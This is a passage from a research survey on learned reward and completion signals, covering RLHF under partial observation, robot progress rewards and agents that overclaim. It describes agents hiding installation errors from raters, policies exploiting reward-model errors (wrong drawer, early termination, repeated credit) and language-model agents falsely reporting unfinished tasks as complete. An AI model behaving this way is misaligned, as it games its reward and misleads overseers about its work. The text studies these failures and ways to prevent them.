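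Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of such cases. Let $G(\xi)$ be the true return of a trajectory and $G_{\text{obs}}(\xi)$ the return that a rater expects after seeing only part of it. The rater's overestimation and underestimation errors are

$$E^+=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}-G),\qquad E^-=\max(0,\;G-G_{\text{obs}})$$

Averaging over all the attempts that a policy $\pi$ produces gives its mean overestimation error $\bar E^+(\pi)$, mean underestimation error $\bar E^-(\pi)$, mean true return $J(\pi)$ and mean apparent return $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its $\bar E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher, so that it looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more. It shows *overjustification* if its $\bar E^-$ and $J$ are both lower, so that it removes doubts about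 its work but does worse. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

### A hidden installation error

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. It can run the CUDA installation normally or with a command that hides error messages. The rater sees only a log. If the installation fails with its errors hidden, the log is the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

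Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees no message about CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. The rater also dislikes hidden failures slightly more than visible ones.

| What happened | True return | Return the rater expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both installations worked | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
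| Agent stopped after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of −5 and 1. Attempting the installation openly has the same true and apparent average, $0.5\times11+0.5\times(-4)=3.5$. Hiding errors has a true average of 3 but an apparent average of $0.5\times11+0.5\times(-2)=4.5$. An agent trained on the rater's judgements therefore learns to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. It would stop if the rater's suspicion rose above $5/6$, or about 83%.

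Making the rater more suspicious doesn't always improve the agent's behaviour. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping after the drivers is the best policy, with a true return of 1, but the rater estimates its return as $0.9\times(-5)+0.1\times1=-4.4$. Attempting the installation openly averages −2.5 in both true return and the rater's estimate, so the agent tries an installation that will probably fail in order to avoid being suspected of hiding a failure. This behaviour is called overjustification. A robot might similarly hold each tightened joint up to the camera and run out of time to finish the aeroplane.

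### When the theorem holds

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two problems must occur under certain conditions. They assume that each state always gives the rater the same observation, and that the rater chooses between attempts according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using the returns the rater expects from what they saw. They also assume that the learning method has unlimited comparisons and treats the choices as if the rater had seen everything.

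The theorem then compares two policies. One has the highest possible apparent return but not the highest true return, and the other has the highest true return but not the highest apparent return. The proof follows from the definitions, because for any policy

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, so it must have a higher $\bar E^+$, a lower $\bar E^-$, or both.

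The theorem doesn't show that every partial view causes harm, and it doesn't apply when the policy that looks best is also truly best. Real raters don't follow the formula exactly, and real agents may never find the policy that looks best. The false grasp shows that a robot can find such a policy in practice, but not how often.

### Remedies for a partial view

The simplest remedy is to show the rater more of the scene. A side camera would have shown the gap between the hand and the ball. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining many judgements from partial views, which are easier to collect, with a few based on everything that happened.

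Using several raters helps if they make different mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three watch the same misleading video of a hand that seems to be holding a ball, they may all make the same mistake, and their agreement is no evidence that the hand is holding it. Showing each rater the scene from a different angle would be better.

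Another approach is to model what the evaluator believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) explains this with the false grasp, in which the evaluator believes a hand is holding a ball when it is only hovering in front of it. If a program models that belief, it can apply the evaluator's approval to holding the ball instead of hovering, which makes the approval useful even though the belief was false.

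Lang and colleagues tried a version of this with a simulated rater in four settings. Ordinary learning never found the best policy. A method that knew the rater's exact beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. It failed in the CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, so no number of comparisons can show whether the rater values those two outcomes differently.

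Lang and Forré give a similar example with code. If a rater never notices security flaws, a reward that favours flaws fits the ratings as well as one that penalises them. Adding a piece of code in which the rater does notice the flaw removes the ambiguity. For the aeroplane, this would mean showing raters at least one screw that visibly fails to hold. The proposal is still theoretical, and someone would have to find out what real raters believe. Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained models could help with this.

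Raters can also decline to answer. Christiano and colleagues left out of the training data any pair of clips that people couldn't compare. This avoids forced guesses, but it leaves the reward model without evidence about the attempts that are hardest to judge. Treating unclear attempts as failures only partly solves this. In the CUDA example, giving every silent log −5 would stop the agent from hiding errors when the installation works half the time. When it works only 10% of the time, the same rule would push the agent into the hopeless attempt. An abstention is most useful when it leads someone to look for more evidence, for example by checking whether CUDA runs.

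### Mistakes and vague boundaries

When two people disagree about whether a subtask is complete, one may have missed something, or the idea of completion may be too vague to settle the matter. *Dwell Times Reveal Effects of Abstract Event Type on Attention Allocation* distinguishes events with a natural end, such as filling a glass with milk, from events without one, such as shaking a bottle. A viewer can see that the glass is nearly full and expect the pouring to stop, but how long someone shakes the bottle may depend on a goal the viewer can't see. Flattening a shirt falls in between, because a viewer can see the wrinkles, but how many are acceptable depends on the next fold and the owner.

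More evidence can help separate the two kinds of disagreement. If two people disagree about a screw, they can pull on the wing to find out who is right. If they still disagree about a shirt after inspecting it from every side, they probably have different standards or no exact standard. Asking each of them again later helps distinguish these cases, since a person with a firm standard should repeat their answer. Cao and colleagues' acceptance rate for boundary labels can't distinguish the kinds of disagreement, because it doesn't measure agreement between annotators.

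Training labels should depend on why annotators disagree. Suppose five annotators mark the end of flattening a shirt at 80, 82, 83, 85 and 90 seconds. If there was a clear end and some of them were slow or careless, the median of 83 seconds is a sensible estimate, and the label would be 0 before that time and 1 afterwards. If they all watched carefully but drew the line in different places, a better label is the share who consider the shirt flat enough. It would rise to 0.2 at 80 seconds, 0.4 at 82, 0.6 at 83, 0.8 at 85 and 1 at 90. A majority vote would instead switch the label from 0 to 1 at 83 seconds, when two of the five did not yet consider the shirt flat enough.

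Research on films gives some support for keeping the share of people who marked each boundary. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* reports that when more people had marked a boundary, a separate group tended to rate it as stronger. *The neural basis of event segmentation* counted a moment as a boundary if at least 5 of 16 viewers had marked it. This threshold removes accidental presses, but it treats a boundary marked by 5 viewers the same as one marked by all 16.

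The right action also depends on what a label means. If 0.6 means a 60% chance that a screw is tight, the robot should test the screw. If it means that three in five people would call a shirt flat enough, another test won't help, but smoothing the shirt once more might satisfy the other two. Raters should therefore have separate answers for "I can't see" and "it's borderline". For a robot in someone's home, a few borderline examples labelled by the owner may be more useful than many labelled by other people.

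## Whether a learned completion signal survives being optimised

A reward model can match people's judgements on 99 of every 100 recorded attempts at flattening a shirt and still train a robot badly. During practice, the robot tries thousands of movements that appear in no recording, and training makes it repeat the ones that score well. If the model scores one odd way of bunching the cloth as a flat shirt, the robot only has to do it by chance a few times before it learns to do it regularly. This error was rare in the recordings because nobody had a reason to bunch the cloth that way.

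Many training methods maximise the average score minus a penalty for departing from the starting policy. In the ideal case, the result is

$$p'(\xi)\propto p(\xi)\,e^{r(\xi)/\beta}$$

Here $p(\xi)$ is the probability that the starting policy produces trajectory $\xi$, $p'(\xi)$ is the probability after training, $r(\xi)$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A type of failure becomes more common if it scores better than the attempts it replaces, even if a real success would score higher.

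### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from RoboMeter, the general-purpose reward model that Cao and colleagues also tested. Some failed attempts opened the upper drawer instead, and RoboMeter scored these almost as highly as successes.

| Type of attempt | Share before training | Average score | Share by the formula | Share after training |
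|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failures | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

The 0.18 follows from the other averages. The fourth column assumes that every attempt earns the average for its type and that $\beta=0.5$. We chose that value to give a change of about the right size, so the close match doesn't test the formula. The column does show how training can replace low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong drawers.

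When Luo and colleagues trained the same policy on the simulator's true completion signal, its success rate rose by 13.9 percentage points. The rate at which it opened the wrong drawer rose by only 1.6 points, which could be chance. The learned reward, RoboMeter, therefore caused the increase in wrong drawers seen when the policy was trained on it. On a real robot, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials, compared with 24% for policies trained in simulation on RoboMeter and 10% for those trained on the true signal.

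An engineer could easily miss this, because the success rate goes up and the reward model looks accurate. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But it outscored a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time, and these made up just 17% of the failures:

$$0.17\times0.54+0.83\times0.91\approx0.85$$

Li and colleagues found other shortcuts when they trained video-generating models on two general-purpose rewards. Blur or shadow hid physical faults in some videos, and others avoided mistakes because hardly anything in them moved.

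### Ending a subtask too early

If a reward model also decides when a subtask is over, the agent can exploit the model's errors in that decision too. During training in *Robometer* (2026), an attempt ends as a success once the RoboMeter model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a two-stage task, the same kind of detection moves the robot on to the second stage.

The robot gains from a false detection even without a bonus for completion, because at each step it loses 1 point and gets back only the model's progress estimate. At an estimated progress of 0.5, it loses 0.5 points per step, so triggering the detector 100 steps early saves it 50 points.

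In one set of drawer attempts, Luo and colleagues found that the 0.6 threshold accepted 89% of wrong drawers but only 73% of real successes. Training with the full procedure raised the success rate by 5.7 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 11.1. A stricter threshold might well reject more successes than failures. In a longer task, a false detection also affects later subtasks, since a robot that reaches for the drill when the screw is only half inserted starts the next subtask from the wrong state.

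Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dream2Reward* that a progress estimate can also stay high after a wrong movement. Their model predicts how the scene would change in a successful attempt and compares the robot's actual movement with that prediction, so overshooting or standing still lowers the reward. They report less reward exploitation in both online and offline training.

### Earning credit twice for one screw

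Suppose a robot building the model aeroplane has finished six of the nine subtasks, and earns a reward of 1/9 each time the reward model detects a completed subtask. Finishing the last three would earn it 3/9, or about 0.33. It could instead earn 10/9, or about 1.11, by inserting the screw ten times and pulling it out after each of the first nine, which would leave the aeroplane unfinished.

Paying the change in estimated progress removes this gain, as it did for the agent that dropped the duck. Ten insertions and nine removals then earn 1/9, the same as inserting the screw once. Without discounting, everything between the first and last estimates cancels:

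$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(P_{t+1}-P_t)=P_T-P_0$$

Estimated progress lies between 0 and 1, so the total reward can't exceed 1, however wrong the intermediate estimates are. The robot can still raise its reward by making the final estimate too high.

With discounting, a later loss counts for less than an equal earlier gain, so the two no longer cancel. If $\gamma=0.99$ and the robot removes the screw ten steps after inserting it, it keeps $(1-0.99^{10})/9\approx0.011$, or about a tenth of the credit for inserting it. Leaving the screw in still earns more, so endlessly inserting and removing it is not the main danger.

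Haste is a bigger problem. Suppose a robot can raise its progress by 0.5 by folding a shirt over a pleat at step 10, but then has to unfold it at step 60 and fold it again at step 110. A more careful robot flattens the shirt first and folds it once, at step 80. Their discounted returns are

$$0.5\,(0.99^{10}-0.99^{60}+0.99^{110})\approx0.34,\qquad 0.5\times0.99^{80}\approx0.22$$

The hasty robot earns more, although it finishes 30 steps later.

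The remedy is to set the reward to $\gamma P_{t+1}-P_t$, the potential shaping that Skalse and colleagues analysed. The discounted sum is then $\gamma^T P_T-P_0$, so two attempts that both last 200 steps and end at the same progress receive the same total. If the designer also sets progress to 0 when an attempt ends, the total is $-P_0$ whatever the robot does. Progress then only guides learning, and the reward for finishing must come from elsewhere, such as a person's verdict.

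### Closing an empty drawer

To store an object in a drawer, a robot must open the drawer, put the object in and close it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboLongR* that closing an empty drawer produces an image much like that of a completed task. A model that judges progress from the latest image could therefore credit the third subtask even though the robot skipped the second.

Successful demonstrations contain no examples of this mistake, so RoboLongR creates some by cutting a recording into segments and swapping two neighbouring ones, so that "open, place, close" becomes "open, close, place". The target for the model's score rises towards 1 over the original recording, but in the altered one it drops to 0 at the first misplaced segment and stays there.

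Nobody has to mark these segments. The first round of training cuts each recording into equal parts, and the second cuts it where the predicted progress curve bends most sharply. These cuts may not match the steps a person would name. Other parts of the method, including policy training, use named stages.

The reward model needs memory to use what it learns about order. A transformer examines up to 100 frames at a time, and a recurrent network carries forward information from earlier frames, so once the drawer has closed, the model can still register that an object went into it.

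The program corrects the reward model while the robot practises. It flags any failed attempt whose score ever exceeded 0.65. After three flagged attempts in a row at the same task, it updates the model once to push the scores for all three towards 0. This needs only a success-or-failure verdict for each attempt, which the simulator supplied. But the verdict doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. If the robot opened the drawer correctly but then closed it empty, the update lowers the score for opening it too.

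The researchers trained the reward model on demonstrations of 88 simulated tasks and on 4,000 real robot recordings. They then used it to train robots on 18 other long tasks, starting from 20 demonstrations of each.

| Training method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.8% |
| Practice with a success signal at the end | 6.8% |
| Practice with ReWiND's reward | 22.6% |
| Practice with RoboLongR | 31.8% |
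| RoboLongR without swapped segments | 24.3% |
| RoboLongR without correction | 28.4% |
| RoboLongR without recurrent memory | 28.9% |

ReWiND's reward stayed fixed during practice, so part of RoboLongR's advantage could come from correcting its reward. But RoboLongR still did better than ReWiND without that correction. The swapped segments made the largest difference. RoboLongR's advantage over ReWiND was 14.2 points on tasks with a strict order and 4.2 on tasks with a flexible one. This fits the explanation that order matters, although the two groups of tasks also require different movements.

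A separate test used 180 new demonstrations, each paired with a copy in which two segments were swapped. RoboLongR scored the correct version higher in 90% of pairs and ReWiND in 55%. A model could pass this test just by detecting the visible joins between segments in the swapped copy. To check for this, the researchers replaced a segment with the matching one from another demonstration, which also creates joins but keeps the order. RoboLongR's average score fell by 0.05, compared with 0.40 for the swaps, so the joins probably explain little of the result.

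On a real robot arm, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and ReWiND in 10. When the task was storing an object in a drawer, RoboLongR succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and ReWiND in 2. The person judging the videos didn't know which method had trained the robot.

RoboLongR's reward design has a serious weakness. The reward at every step is the progress score itself, and finishing ends the attempt without a bonus. With the method's discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stays at a score of 0.9 for 400 steps collects about 88 points, while one that finishes immediately collects at most 1 point. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this can favour long unfinished attempts. Their robots did learn to finish more often within 200,000 steps of practice per task, but more training might teach them to delay finishing.

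The policy also has no access to the reward model's memory. It receives only the current images, the robot's own position, the instruction and a stage label that stays fixed throughout each practice attempt, so it can't tell whether the object is inside a closed drawer. Early and colleagues' agents did poorly without the hidden state, so giving it to this policy would be an obvious thing to try.

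### Paying only for confident progress

A reward model can also withhold reward when its estimate is doubtful. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a single successful demonstration per task. It cuts the demonstration into short overlapping clips and gives each a progress value based on its position in the recording. During practice, the model compares the robot's latest five frames with every clip to find the best match.

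The robot earns 1 point only if the match is strong enough and its estimated progress is higher than every earlier confident estimate. The program sets the required match strength for each clip by comparing the demonstration with itself. Because repeated progress doesn't count, the robot earns no points for unfolding and refolding a shirt. It also loses no points if it crumples a finished one.

Yang and colleagues compared the rewards for one failed and one successful attempt at folding cloth. The failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one with the confidence test, and 1.89 times as much without it. This is only one pair, but removing the test also worsened learning in both simulated tasks where they tried it. Making the test too strict hurt too, because it withheld reward for real progress.

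A real two-armed robot folded clothes successfully in 2 of 30 trials before practice and 25 of 30 after 90 practice attempts. It succeeded 9 times with RoboMeter's reward and 7 times with a simple success-or-failure reward. These figures compare whole reward methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the confidence test.

Confidence offers little protection when a wrong attempt looks exactly like part of the demonstration. Suppose the demonstration of storing an object has 60 clips, 20 for each subtask. A robot that goes straight to closing the drawer can earn at most 20 points. One that opens the drawer and closes it empty can earn up to 40, provided the model doesn't detect that the object is missing. Yang and colleagues also say repetitive tasks are difficult because similar scenes occur at different levels of progress.

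### Retraining and human checks

Retraining on the robot's own attempts gives the reward model examples of the mistakes the robot makes. The clearest measurement of this correction's effect is in RoboLongR, where it raised average success from 28.4% to 31.8%. The correction used only verdicts on whole attempts, and labels that show where an attempt went wrong might help more.

People supply such labels for SARM2 only once, for attempts by the first and weakest policy. RoboMeter was retrained in the same way, but robots trained with it succeeded in 5 of 12 trials with crumpled shorts, compared with 8 of 12 for SARM2, and in 13 of 20 trials on the whiteboard, compared with 18 of 20. Retraining therefore does not make all reward models equally useful.

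Kim and colleagues avoid the labelling by having REDS mark failures automatically. If the match between the images and the description of a subtask falls below the lowest level in successful demonstrations, the program treats that subtask as failed for the rest of the attempt. This should catch attempts that look unusual, but an attempt that the model wrongly rewards will probably pass the test too.

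A few human answers can correct such errors. In Singh and colleagues' mug task, 25 answers raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. But a reward based only on judgements of the final outcome may be too sparse, since Chen and colleagues' robot did not improve with crumpled shorts when it practised with that reward alone.

People can also check for problems before training starts. Luo and colleagues propose running the starting policy 120 to 512 times and sorting the attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures averaged 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. Luo and colleagues used a simulator to sort the attempts, but a person could sort them from video, which would be far less work than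 judging the 5,040 attempts in one training run.

This check gave the right answer in all nine experiments, and seven of the predictions came before training. One experiment involved stacking a red cube next to a similar decoy. The check predicted trouble in one of three arrangements, where the share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, it fell to zero. The check can't detect a trick that the starting policy never performs, and long training may produce new ones.

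Luo and colleagues also fixed the drawer reward. After each simulated attempt, their program put every object the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered the images again and had RoboMeter score the new images. An open upper drawer then earned no reward. On the real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 11% of trials instead of 24%, and their success rate was about the same.

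### Online practice and reweighted demonstrations

Some of the best results for learned progress rewards come from experiments in which the robot never practised with the reward. SARM's T-shirt policies, for instance, only copied recorded actions, and an overrated movement could be weighted at most twice as heavily as an average one. A robot that practises with the reward can repeat an overrated movement until it dominates its behaviour.

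| Experiment | How the robot used the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, crumpled T-shirt | Reweighted demonstrations | 8 of 12 |
| Grana, aeroplane and red car | Reweighted recorded attempts | 31 of 48 |
| SARM2, crumpled shorts | Reweighted demonstrations | 5 of 12 |
| SARM2, crumpled shorts | Three rounds of practice | 8 of 12 |
| RARM, clothes | Online practice | 25 of 30 |
| RoboLongR, 18 simulated tasks | Online practice | 31.8% |
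| RoboMeter, middle drawer | Online practice | Success and wrong drawers both rose |

SARM2 allows the most direct comparison between reweighting demonstrations and practice. With flat shorts, reweighting succeeded in 6 of 12 trials and practice in all 12. With the whiteboard, reweighting succeeded in 10 of 20 and practice in 18 of 20. The reward therefore survived some optimisation. But people had retrained the reward model before the practice rounds, and the training method kept the robot close to its original policy, which limited its chances to find errors in the reward. RARM's real robot also practised by adjusting the random input to an existing policy rather than changing the policy itself, though its simulated robots learned from scratch.

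### Agents that report unfinished work as done

Language-model agents often announce that a task is complete when it isn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports results on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps where a database records what the agent changed. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures included a false claim of success. Some agents had looked up information without changing anything.

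Language models that judged these attempts were poor at spotting the false claims. On AppWorld, the best judge did little better than chance, and judges tended to treat longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. On another benchmark, confident closing messages misled them. An agent trained on these verdicts could learn to write confident messages or take extra actions without completing the task.

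False claims are also common when the agent has done part of the job. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 52.8% of runs where an agent left a requested review incomplete, it explicitly claimed to have finished. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention the gap, and it disclosed the gap in only about a fifth.

Robot-like agents in simulated environments also report tasks as complete when they aren't, but usually well before the end. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that these false reports were rare or absent once an agent had made more than 75% of the progress towards its goal, so a rough progress estimate might catch many of them. Some agents also failed to report tasks they had completed. InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state in 399 attempts but didn't report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around.

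Training may partly cause overclaiming. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a report of finished work, 0.4 for an honest report of partial work and 0 for a false report that it detects. Falsely reporting partial work as finished then scores higher on average than reporting it honestly, unless the grader detects at least 60% of false reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests this kind of explanation but does not test it. It cites OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its older model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

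Easy training tasks can hide the problem. If finishing the work takes little effort, an agent whose goal is credit for finishing and one whose goal is credit for claiming to finish will both do it. Their rewards match, as they did for the two explanations of the roll and the loop, and their behaviour differs only when the work takes more effort.

To exploit a faulty judge, an agent must also find the fault. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checks in language-model training, describes an experiment in which performance collapsed in 5 of 10 training runs after the model found answers that the judge wrongly accepted. Of those answers, 88% were empty.

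We found no study that measures how much a change in training reduces false reports of completion, though one may exist. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a plausible step, removing tasks the agent cannot do. Some of its automatically generated tasks required the agent to understand images but gave it no working tool for doing so, and a convincing fabricated result could then earn credit as progress. An audit of 4,352 attempts confirmed four cases of agents exploiting the evaluation, all from repeated runs of one task. This suggests a faulty task more than a general habit, but the audit did not compare the rate before and after the repairs.
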